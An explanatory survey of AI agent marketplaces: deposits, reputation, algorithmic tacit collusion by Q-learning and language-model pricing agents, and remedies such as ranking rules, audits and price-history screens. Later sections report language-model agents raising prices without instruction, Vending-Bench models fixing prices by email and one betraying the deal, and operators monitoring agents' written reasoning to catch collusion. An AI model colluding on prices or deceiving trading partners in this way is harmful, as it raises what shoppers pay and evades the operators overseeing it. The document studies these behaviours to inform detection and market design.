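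Ng and Shen's market is also limited because all 18 traders are copies of DeepSeek-V3. If that model tends to avoid penalty clauses, every trader will avoid them, whereas a real market would include some that would sign. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) matched six different models with one another in four simple games, and contracts and mediation worked best. The poor result for contracts in Ng and Shen's market may therefore be due to DeepSeek-V3 or the slow signing procedure. In *CoopEval*, cooperation based on repeated play weakened sharply when partners changed, as they constantly do on a large marketplace.

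The mediator resembles an escrow service, but it transferred both sides' goods itself, without errors or fees. The result therefore applies best to things a marketplace can transfer within its own system, such as electronic tickets, and is weak evidence about goods sent by post, such as cameras.

### What "Virtual Agent Economies" proposes

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose rules for whole economies of agents. They expect agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise, and they worry about a sudden crash like the one that automated trading is thought to have caused in 2010. They suggest building "sandbox economies", which are linked markets for agents with connections to the ordinary economy that people can control. A separate currency for agents could slow the spread of losses. They recommend trying all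 this first in small, supervised pilots.

Several of the paper's proposals are relevant to reputation. A marketplace could give a seller's agent signed credentials, for example for completed sales, that buyers on other sites could check. A seller with a good record on eBay would then not have to start from nothing on Depop. However, the agent holds its own credentials and could show only the good ones, so a bad record would matter on other sites only if buyers expected a full set or the issuer withdrew the good ones. The paper also recommends a simple type of identifier for disposable agents that do temporary jobs. This is convenient, but such an agent has no reputation to lose, so it would need the larger deposit of $400 in the camera example.

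Another proposal is to give every user the same amount of agent currency and let their agents bid for scarce resources. A marketplace could apply this to a sale of 50 watches, so the richest shoppers would not automatically win. It would have to require personhood credentials to stop anyone from collecting several allowances. Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents might still bid better.

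The paper proposes three levels of supervision. Software would watch trades as they happen, a second automated system could freeze suspicious accounts or payments while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Tamper-proof records of what each agent did would support all three. A freeze would work like escrow imposed after a trade, and it would need a time limit, because an honest shop can fail while it waits for its money. The paper reports no experiments, so these remain design ideas.

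### Whether deposits shut out small sellers

Deposits tie up money that small sellers may need for stock. A seller in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* had $18 a round, enough to make four good products at $4 each. If the $8 deposit on each product had to come out of the same $18, the seller could afford to make only one.

Friedman and Resnick found a similar problem with entry fees, since a fee high enough to deter rich players can keep poor ones out. Deposits are less harsh because honest sellers get them back and a marketplace can match them to what a seller could gain by cheating. Suppose a kettle seller could gain $20 an order by cheating, again with a one-in-two chance of being caught. A newcomer with no reputation could start with one open order and a $40 deposit. With ten open orders, the deposit would be $400, or $300 once the shop had a reputation worth $100. Splitting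 the ten orders among ten new accounts would not reduce the total, because each account would need its own $40 deposit.

A marketplace could also build up the deposit from sales. If it kept back 10 per cent of each payout, a seller would have a $300 deposit after $3,000 in sales, without paying anything in advance. Until then, escrow and a limit on open orders could protect buyers.

Insurance is a weaker substitute. An insurer could promise to pay cheated buyers for a small premium, but the seller would then lose little by cheating, as Friedman and Resnick also noted. Insurance would deter fraud only if the insurer could recover the money from the seller or raise the premium, and a seller with a disposable identity could avoid both.

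Deposits may help newcomers, because they give buyers a reason to trust a seller with no ratings. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), which appears to draw on the same experiment as Mehta and colleagues' paper, found that backing a claim with a deposit raised sales nearly twice as much as reputation did. Deposits also brought forward a product's first sale by nearly half the length of the experiment. The human participants played buyers, so the result does not show whether a seller short of cash could have afforded the deposit.

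## How pricing algorithms can raise prices without an agreement

Deposits and ratings deter sellers from breaking promises, but a seller can keep every promise and still overcharge. Two shops that agree to sell a kettle for $50 instead of $40 have formed a cartel. Shoppers pay just as much if the shops' pricing software settles on $50 without an agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion and have studied it in simulations, at petrol stations, on Amazon and, since 2024, with language models setting the prices.

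### Competitive, monopoly and collusive prices

Suppose two shops sell similar kettles that cost them $20 each, and each shop's daily sales are:

kettles sold = 80 − 2 × own price + rival's price

If both shops charge $40, each sells 40 kettles and makes a profit of $800 a day. Neither can earn more by changing its own price alone, so $40 is the competitive price. If both charge $50, each sells 30 kettles and makes $900. A single company that owned both shops could not earn more at any other price, so $50 is the monopoly price. A collusive price is a price above the competitive level that each seller maintains because it expects to earn less if it undercuts the other.

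Without that expectation, the $50 price would not last. A shop that cut its price to $42.50 while the other stayed at $50 would earn $1,012.50 that day, and its rival would earn only $675. But if the rival then charged $40 for two days, the first shop would earn $100 a day less than the $900 it earned before the cut, and that $200 loss would outweigh the $112.50 it gained.

Researchers often measure collusion with a profit-gain index:

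profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are at the monopoly level. If profits are 100 under competition, 150 under monopoly and 140 in the market being studied, the index is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The index can understate harm to shoppers when prices rise above the monopoly level. If both kettle shops charged $60, each would earn $800 and the index would be 0, although shoppers would pay $20 more than under competition.

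### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Much of the current debate began with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated a market with two sellers, each using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program chose among 15 prices and based its choice only on the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round, which could be any of 225 pairs. For each pair, it kept a table of estimates of the total future profit from charging each of the 15 prices next, 3,375 estimates in all.

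After each round, the program updated one entry. With the settings that the researchers studied most closely, the rule was:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

Suppose a program estimates that cutting its price is worth 100. It makes the cut and earns 8 instead of its usual 5, but its rival then cuts too, and the program's highest estimate in the new situation is 90. The experience is worth 8 + 0.95 × 90, or 93.5, so the estimate for cutting falls to about 99. If this keeps happening, the program stops cutting its price, even though each cut raised its immediate profit.

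The programs at first chose prices at random, then did so less often over time. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate. By the time their pricing settled, the profit-gain index was 0.85. It stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round and tracked the response. If the product cost sellers $10, the competitive price would be about $14.70 and the monopoly price about $19.20. A common response went like this:

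1. Both programs had settled on $17.80. The researchers made one of them charge less.
2. In the next round, the other program cut its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly $15.40. The program that had made the first cut also kept its price low.
3. Both then raised their prices step by step, and usually returned to the old level within five to seven rounds.

The cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. The return to high prices mattered because the programs were still experimenting as they learned. If one random price cut had set off a permanent price war, they could not have stayed at $17.80 for long.

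Pricing software can also keep prices high because it hasn't learned that cutting them would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested for this by removing the conditions that make it possible to deter price cuts through punishment. Programs with no memory of past prices made only modest extra profits, and the profit index fell to 0.16 for programs that gave little weight to the future. In about half of the ordinary sessions, each program's strategy was the best possible response to the other's, and on average the programs lost only 0.2 per cent of their profit by not responding optimally.

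Other researchers still doubt that such results always involve punishment. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews studies that trace some of the high prices to too little experimentation or to the learning rule itself. One study found that prices depend on whether a program also calculates what it would have earned at other prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that shoppers lose the same amount whatever the cause. But the cause affects how long high prices are likely to last, because a merchant has a reason to replace software that misses profitable price cuts, but not software that avoids cuts because rivals would retaliate.

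Learning was also very slow. At mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices started to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation first. To test whether such training would carry over, they matched trained programs with new rivals. The index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. But even a tenth of eight years is more than nine months, and a marketplace seller's rivals may have changed again by then.

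The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It also fell below 0.6 when one seller entered and left a two-seller market at random. The programs still punished price cuts in that version, but so mildly that a cut was often profitable. That version is the closest to a product page on Amazon, which a new seller can join at any time. These experiments show that software can learn to collude, but they are weak evidence that Q-learning programs would do so on a busy marketplace.

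### Fast responses that need no learning

Pricing software can weaken competition even if it doesn't learn. Suppose shop B's repricer matches shop A's kettle price within five minutes. If both shops charge $50 and A cuts its price to $42.50, B follows almost at once, and A earns about $844 a day instead of $900. If both start at $40, A can raise its price to $50, knowing that B will match it. A can do this just by noticing how B's software behaves, without trusting or threatening B.

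Matching is an extreme rule, and B might prefer one that serves it better. Suppose B's software always picks the most profitable reply to A's price. A's best price is then about $41.43, and B's software sets $40.36. A earns $804 and B, the faster shop, earns $829. Both earn more than the $800 each would earn under ordinary competition, and the profit-gain index is 0.16.

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) develops this idea in a model where sellers differ in how often they change prices and choose rules that respond to their rivals. In the model, even simple rules can raise prices and make mergers more harmful. A 2019 version of the paper used hourly prices of over-the-counter medicines from five large online retailers and found evidence that their pricing technology differed. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay, 2022) treats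 the higher prices as a separate kind of harm because they arise without collusion.

This route needs no training period and can begin when a single seller buys faster software, but it depends on that seller being a major competitor. If 20 shops sell the same kettle and only B matches A's prices, A can still gain by undercutting the other 18. The effect should be strongest where a few large sellers make most of the sales, as with the five medicine retailers.

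### What happened at German petrol stations

Automated pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No list showed which stations used it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly in ways that suggested they had adopted it. Most of the changes came at about the time the software became available.

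Simply comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station might adopt it in response to changes in its local market. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, since headquarters' decisions are less likely to depend on any one station's local market.

Assad and colleagues report that margins, the difference between the price of fuel and what the station pays for it, rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change when one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to their 2020 working paper. Lee reports the same pattern from the published version.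 Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, conclude that the software may have softened competition.

A 28 per cent rise in margins means a much smaller rise in price. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre that sold for €1.40, the increase would add about 2 cents, or 1.6 per cent of the price. The study cannot show what the software was doing. Brown and MacKay's model predicts some increase even when only one seller has faster software, so the German result fits better with programs responding to each other, whether they learned to do so or a programmer wrote the responses.

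Petrol stations have only a few rivals nearby, all selling almost the same thing, and new stations cannot open quickly. The finding is therefore good evidence for product pages with two or three established sellers, but weaker evidence for a page that 30 merchants can join.

### What repricing software did on Amazon

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* provides the best evidence from a marketplace. It compares sellers' prices before and after they began using repricing tools. At first, sellers who adopted a tool lowered their prices by 16.93 per cent, and market prices fell by 9.67 per cent.

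Price cuts like these leave sellers with thin margins, so the companies that make repricing tools developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get competitors to raise theirs. Suppose two shops using repricing tools have undercut each other until both charge about $36 for a kettle. Overnight, the first shop's tool raises its price to $45. If the second shop's tool is set to stay one cent below the cheapest rival, it raises its price to $44.99, and the two shops start undercutting each other again. But if a third shop still charges $36, the second shop's price stays near $36 and the reset fails.

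Musolff found that resetting worked in markets with fewer than six serious competitors. Competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. If a $40 kettle went through both changes, repricing would first lower its price to about $36, and resetting would then raise it back to about $40. The two estimates come from different events, so the changes may not cancel out for a real product.

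Price cycles of this kind were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller who used a repricing tool. But Musolff's model suggests that the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, and that cycles could become much more common even if the tools don't improve. The Sling, a website on competition policy, found companies advertising that their repricing tools "avoid price wars" and "look to raise prices 24/7" once a client has won the Buy Box.

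This evidence applies to large marketplaces more directly than any simulation does. The price increase comes from pages with few serious competitors, which limits how widely the finding applies. A page that lists 20 sellers may still have few serious competitors, because a shop with slow delivery or a poor record has little chance of winning the featured offer at any price.

### Language models as price-setters

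Language models don't need years of practice in a particular market, which removes the main practical objection to Calvano and colleagues' result. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, and could leave written plans for itself. The agents could not communicate, and the researchers did not tell them how demand worked or that their rival was software. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

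The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the agent to explore different prices. The first also told it not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the second told it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions. With the first, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price for a product costing $10 would be $16.90, about halfway between the competitive price of $14.70 and the monopoly price of $19.20, and the profit-gain index works out at 0.55.

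Neither sentence looks like an instruction to collude, and a merchant could easily write either one. The second gave the agents no new information, since agents with either version already answered, when the researchers asked, that lower prices sell more. The researchers also told some agents to prefer earlier profits. Economic theory predicts that this would have a large effect on prices, because these agents should care less about retaliation, but it had almost none. They still charged an average of $16.85, and they wrote about price wars more often than agents with the original wording.

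Fish and colleagues used the agents' written plans to test why prices stayed high. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. Its price for the $10 product rose by an average of 39 cents. When the new plan was to undercut the rival, the price fell by 38 cents. This is better evidence than the plans alone, because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices. However, the researchers also erased the agent's other notes, so the new sentence was not the only change.

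The GPT-4 agents retaliated only mildly compared with the Q-learning programs. When one agent lowered its price by $1, the other's next price was only about 10 cents lower with the first instructions and 2 cents lower with the second. Fish and colleagues see this as a pattern of rewards and punishments that fades over several rounds. But if a rival responds so little, a price cut may well be profitable. When the researchers gave the two sellers different instructions, the agent whose instructions included the sentence about lower prices charged less and earned more. Some of the collusion among language models may therefore be a failure to maximise profit, and a merchant who experimented with the wording of the instructions could earn more by ending it.

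Most of these runs used GPT-4, which is now very old. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test using the first version of the instructions and GPT-5.2, which was OpenAI's flagship model at the time. The average price was $17.90 and the index was 0.43. Prices were still well above the competitive level, but profits were further from the monopoly level than they had been with GPT-4.

A merchant would find it hard to learn this by asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. Several merchants could each get that assurance, act in good faith and still end up charging high prices.

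### More sellers and different models

Sellers on a marketplace have different goals, data and software. Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion survives such differences, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. Two agents told to value long-run profit set prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. When one was told to value only short-run profit, the increase fell to 10 per cent. When one had less data on its competitor's past prices, it fell to 7 per cent.

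Prices also rose little when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program. They were 2 per cent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above it if the program was still adapting. Pairing a large and a small version of a language model still raised prices by 21 per cent. The larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed, although the pair took longer to settle.

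Lee's experiment put four sellers in each market and used cheap models from four companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model), with as little reasoning as each allowed. A merchant with 5,000 listings might well choose such a model to save money. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit-gain index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. The GPT markets had no profit gain, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. The index would understate the harm to shoppers in those markets, as with the $60 kettles.

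| Experiment | Measure | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers | 5 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning | Profit-gain index | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.56 | Not tested |
| Keppo and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | Price above competitive level | 22% | 36% | 11% | 3% |
| Lee, four cheap models, one model per market | Profit-gain index | Not tested | Not tested | None to 0.79 | Not tested |

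The jump to 36 per cent with three sellers looks odd. One possible explanation is that extra sellers lower the competitive price, which leaves more room for prices to rise above it. With more than three sellers, collusion among Keppo and colleagues' agents weakened quickly, and with five it never became established. But Lee's Claude and Gemini markets stayed highly collusive with four, so the number of sellers needed to protect shoppers depends on the model. Neither experiment included more than five sellers.

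Mixing models did not reliably lower prices in Lee's markets either. On average, mixed markets were about as collusive as single-model markets. Two-model markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same two models. Only markets with one seller from each of the four companies were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

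Gemini raised the price in mixed markets but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek because they charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. This again looks more like a high price that nobody enforces than like the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' experiments. A merchant using Gemini would have a reason to change its software, but the merchants undercutting it would be happy to leave things as they were.

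Some sellers may differ less than they appear to. Fifty merchants who buy the same repricing service may all be using one model with the same instructions, which is closer to Lee's single-model markets than to a market of independent rivals.

Agents can avoid competing by dividing products between them, without raising the price of anything they both sell. Lee describes an experiment in which language-model agents ran two firms that each made two products. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. *Institutional AI* (2026) starts from the same set-up. On a marketplace, two shops might each stop stocking the other's best-selling kettle. An operator that looked only for matching prices would miss this, because the two shops would no longer sell the same kettles.

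### When sellers also compete for advertising

Most of these simulated sellers choose only a price, but sellers on Amazon also bid for advertisements. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) let learning programs set both and compared the results with a large Amazon dataset. When shoppers found it hard to search, the programs could settle on prices below the competitive level.

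Collusion lowers prices in this case because the programs also learn to stop outbidding one another for advertisements. If every seller's software learns to halve its bids, a shop that was spending $6 on advertising per kettle sold saves $3 and can pass some of that on to shoppers. Weaker competition between the programs can therefore help shoppers when it reduces advertising bids, even though it can hurt them when the programs set prices.

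Whether collusion between pricing algorithms raises or lowers prices depends on the product. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, Berman explains that advertising matters more for products like toothpaste, while people search and compare more when they buy electronics. Buyer agents could reduce the number of products for which collusion lowers prices, because an agent can compare 50 brands of toothpaste as easily as 50 laptops. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI buyers.

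### When agents can write to one another

In all the experiments above, sellers could communicate only through their prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulated competition called Vending-Bench Arena in which sellers can also email each other. Each model manages a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and tries to finish with the most money. Some models have engaged in ordinary price-fixing by agreement, although no human asked them to.

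In a round reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three rival models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World, a website about the Claude models. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 emailed one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

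Newer models are not consistently more or less prone to price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. Fable 5, a stronger model released soon afterwards, was the only one to propose price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

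The competition gives agents strong reasons to behave badly. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety testing, reports that the instructions in one version threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. A merchant who asks an agent to clear old stock by the end of the month applies much less pressure. The rounds described here also had only three or four machines, so one email to each rival was enough to organise everybody. With 30 sellers, an agent would have to persuade many more rivals, and Sol's one-cent undercut shows that a tiny price cut can break such a deal.

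A seller's agent can try to arrange a price agreement by contacting a rival shop through the message system that buyers use to ask questions, and the rival's agent may answer within seconds. Those messages pass through the marketplace operator's servers, so a proposal like Sol's would leave a written record, while a repricer that matches every price cut leaves only a list of prices.

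## What a marketplace can do about collusive pricing

A marketplace operator can act on high prices without proving that anybody colluded. It decides which offers shoppers see, how often a listing can change and what data sellers' software receives. Each decision affects whether a seller gains by undercutting a rival.

### Showing shoppers the cheapest offers

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, analysed two ranking rules. The simpler one shows shoppers only the sellers with the lowest prices, for example the cheapest three of five. If the sellers compete, they cut their prices to cost, because a seller outside the cheapest three sells nothing. Shoppers can't buy two products they might have preferred, but in the model they still gain if the marketplace shows more than about 37 per cent of the products.

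The rule works badly against sellers who collude. Suppose two shops sell similar kettles that cost them $20 each, and the marketplace shows only the cheaper shop, which sells (120 − 1.5 × its price) kettles a day. If both charge $50, the marketplace picks one at random each day. That shop sells 45 kettles for a profit of $1,350, so each shop averages $675 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $49 is the only one shown and earns about $670 more than its average that day. But if its rival then charges $20 for two days, the first shop earns nothing on those days and misses out on the $1,350 it would have averaged over them.

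Both shops therefore stay at $50, and shoppers are worse off than before the rule. With both kettles on the page, the shops would have sold 60 a day at that price. In Johnson and colleagues' model, a cartel charges a little less when the marketplace shows fewer products, but never enough to make up for the lost variety. Fast software makes the problem worse because rivals can retaliate within minutes, leaving a price-cutter little time to profit.

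### Rewarding a seller for staying cheap

The second rule protects a seller that cuts its price from retaliation. The cheapest seller wins the page and keeps it the next day, unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is $10 and one shop has cut its kettle to $30. Its rival can take the page only by charging less than $20, which means selling at a loss. The first shop earns $750 every day, more than its $675 share of the cartel's profit. Each shop has the same reason to break away first, and in theory this competition drives the price down to cost.

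Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on two Q-learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues. The table compares the results with those from an ordinary page that shows both products. Shoppers' benefit is what the purchases are worth to them minus what they pay, so it accounts for the loss of variety.

| Rule | Products | Change in price | Change in shoppers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
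| Show the cheapest | Quite different | −7% | −7% |
| Show the cheapest | Close substitutes | −8% | +35% |
| Reward staying cheap | Quite different | −18% | +25% |
| Reward staying cheap | Close substitutes | −15% | +75% |

The results for the second rule are the best that Johnson and colleagues found, and they came when 1 or 4 per cent of shoppers could still see both products. When nobody could, much of the gain disappeared, because a seller that nobody sees sells nothing at any price, so its program has little to learn from. Too large a margin caused a similar problem. Shoppers did better when the programs could tell which seller held the advantage, which is a good reason for an operator to publish the rule. With three sellers and quite different products, the simple rule hurt shoppers at every learning setting tested, while the second rule helped them at 97.8 per cent of the settings.

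The later journal version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), concludes that an operator may have to treat sellers unequally to get these gains. A new shop offering the kettle at $25 would lose to the one already selling it at $30, so the margin can keep out a slightly more efficient newcomer. Applying the margin takes only prices and a record of which seller held the page, but the operator must also check delivery and quality, or sellers will win by cutting those instead. The lost variety matters less for Amazon's featured offer, since the sellers on that page all stock the same product.

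An operator could instead hide any offer above a price ceiling. To set the ceiling, it would need to know what a reasonable price is, but it usually can't see sellers' costs. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) addresses this by having the platform learn one display rule that must work whether sellers' costs are high or low.

Ceilings also carry legal risk. Amazon excludes offers from the Buy Box if it classes their prices as significantly high or uncompetitive. According to *A Price Conscious Marketplace and Market Efficiency*, Germany's cartel office issued a preliminary decision in February 2026 that gave Amazon nine months to stop or adapt this kind of price control. A rule that compares sellers with one another, rather than with a ceiling the operator sets, could raise similar objections.

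*Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) found that the objective of a marketplace's recommendation system strongly influences the prices that sellers' algorithms reach. An operator that earns commission on each sale may not choose the objective that is best for shoppers.

### Slower prices and less information

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* discusses limiting how often sellers can change prices, for example to once a week. This would remove the advantage of software that responds to every price cut within minutes. Of the five medicine retailers that Brown and MacKay studied, two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. The daily retailer charged 10 per cent more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers about 30 per cent more. Using a model, Brown and MacKay estimate that these differences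 in technology raised average prices by 5 per cent, compared with a market in which all five set prices simultaneously.

That 5 per cent is a rough guide to how much simultaneous updates could save shoppers. A marketplace could collect new prices during the day and publish them all at midnight. But sellers could still punish each other's price cuts. Calvano and colleagues' programs set their prices simultaneously in every round and still colluded.

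A marketplace can enforce limits on how often sellers change prices using only the time of each change, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The limits would hurt sellers with a good reason to move quickly, such as a florist with wilting stock or a shop that has typed $4 instead of $40. Brookings warns that sellers might raise their average prices to cover the risk of being stuck with a wrong price. Limiting only increases would let sellers cut prices at any time and would hinder the regular price resets that Musolff studied on Amazon, but sellers might not cut a price if they couldn't raise it again for a week.

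Brookings also considers a rule that would stop sellers from basing prices on rivals' prices but let them respond to demand. Somebody would have to inspect sellers' pricing software to enforce it. A marketplace can more easily remove rivals' prices from the data it sends to sellers' tools, or delay them by a day. Keppo and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this approach, because prices rose much less when one of two agents had less data on its competitor's past prices. But shoppers have to see current prices, and a large seller can pay for software that reads them off the page, so small sellers who rely on the marketplace's data would lose the most.

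Many sellers choose pricing rules from a dashboard, and its design affects what they choose. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment with a realistic dashboard, in which design features that nudged people towards certain rules raised prices. Advice from a language model did not add to the effect. When language models designed the rules themselves, the advanced reasoning models started with high prices and then copied their rivals' moves, which raised prices about as much as the most effective dashboard did. An operator that supplies its own repricing tool could at least avoid making price-raising rules the default.

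### Screening price histories

An operator has every seller's price history and can search it for signs of punishment. Fish and colleagues used this equation:

next price = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price

A positive δ means that a seller tends to lower its price after its rival does, as it would to punish a price cut. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same two sets of instructions. With the first set, which warned agents against undermining profitability, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price and δ was 0.077. With the second, which reminded agents that lower prices sell more, only 29 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but δ was 0.165. A screen that ranked sellers by δ would therefore have rated the more competitive agents as more suspicious.

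A screen for prices that move together can raise false alarms, because competing sellers also follow each other's price cuts. Their prices also move together when a wholesaler charges more or a holiday brings in more shoppers. An operator could reduce these false alarms with data on costs and stock, or by comparing how the same two sellers price products on which they do not compete. An operator can reasonably use such a screen to decide whom to investigate, but not whom to penalise.

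### Auditing a seller's data

Hartline, Long and Zhang's *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes a test that requires a seller's records but not its software. For each price the seller charged, an auditor estimates how much more the seller would have earned by charging a different price on those occasions, with rivals' prices unchanged. The average shortfall is called calibrated regret. If two kettle shops share a page and both charge $50, either could earn $112.50 more a day by cutting its price to $42.50, so each has a regret of $112.50 a day. The regret is zero at the competitive price of $40.

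The auditor needs each price the seller charged, the sales at that price and the probabilities with which the algorithm chose among possible prices. It can't observe what would have sold at a price the seller never tried, so the original test required sellers to try every price occasionally. An honest shop that only uses prices ending in 99 cents would fail that test. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement by having the auditor assume the highest regret consistent with the data. A competitive seller with few sales could still struggle to show that its regret is low.

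Colluding sellers can pass the audit by overstating their costs. If a shop pays $20 for a kettle but persuades the auditor that it pays $35, then $50 becomes its most profitable reply to a rival charging $50, and its regret falls to zero. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness with Q-learning sellers, whose high prices passed when the auditor allowed for costs far above the true ones. An operator could ask for invoices, though sellers will be reluctant to give them to a marketplace that sells competing products.

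The audit is also poorly suited to the harm that Brown and MacKay describe. When shop A prices its kettle at $41.43 and shop B's fast software responds with $40.36, B's regret is zero. A's regret is about $3.60 a day, because A could earn that much more by changing its price if B's price stayed fixed. The audit would therefore clear B, whose software raised the prices, and find a small fault with A.

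In a sandbox test, the seller submits its software and the auditor runs it against simulated rivals. The auditor can cut a rival's price and watch how the software responds, without waiting for a real price cut on the site. But software that keeps prices high against one simulated rival may compete normally on a page with 20 real ones. If the software runs on a language model, the auditor also needs the exact model and the seller's instructions to it, and must retest whenever either changes.

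### Tests on language-model sellers

A marketplace operator may be able to detect some collusive pricing by reading the reasoning a language model writes before it sets a price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared what nine models wrote with how they priced. The rivals GPT-5 said it was watching were usually the ones its prices responded to, yet it charged more than the competitive price. A monitor looking for dishonest reasoning would have had little reason to suspect it. The Claude models that kept prices high wrote openly about cooperating, so a search for such language might catch them. The operator would first have to get the reasoning from the merchant or the agent's supplier.

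Adding a third seller reduced collusive pricing. The profit-gain index fell from 0.98 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.56 to 0.27 for GPT-5. Results varied widely between runs, and each model had only six runs with three sellers.

Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The first was a warning in the agents' instructions that somebody was monitoring the market. The second was a hidden penalty that reduced a seller's profit by the chance of detection times its accumulated overcharge. The third was an extra seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. The table shows the results for agents with the first set of instructions, scaled to a product that costs $10.

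| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17.30 | $14.73 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $15.82 | $14.73 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | $15.08 | $14.73 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | $13.25 | $13.80 | 0 of 7 |

With no remedy, agents with the second set of instructions charged an average of $13.98, so the merchant's choice of wording lowered prices more than the warning or the penalty did. An operator could imitate the penalty by raising a seller's commission, but it would have to know the competitive price, which Garra could calculate only because the market was simulated. A shop that had paid more for its stock would look like a colluder. Bringing in another seller requires no such estimate, so it is the more practical remedy, though seven runs of one model are weak evidence for the size of any of these effects.

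### Where the law draws the line

American antitrust law punishes agreements to fix prices, but sellers who watch one another and independently arrive at the same high price generally break no law. An agreement between people to fix prices is illegal even if software carries it out. In 2015 David Topkins, an executive at a company that sold posters, agreed to plead guilty to fixing prices on Amazon Marketplace and to pay a $20,000 fine. The Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing* describes how Topkins and his co-conspirators agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. Three other Amazon sellers later pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of DVDs and Blu-ray discs, the Department of Justice announced.

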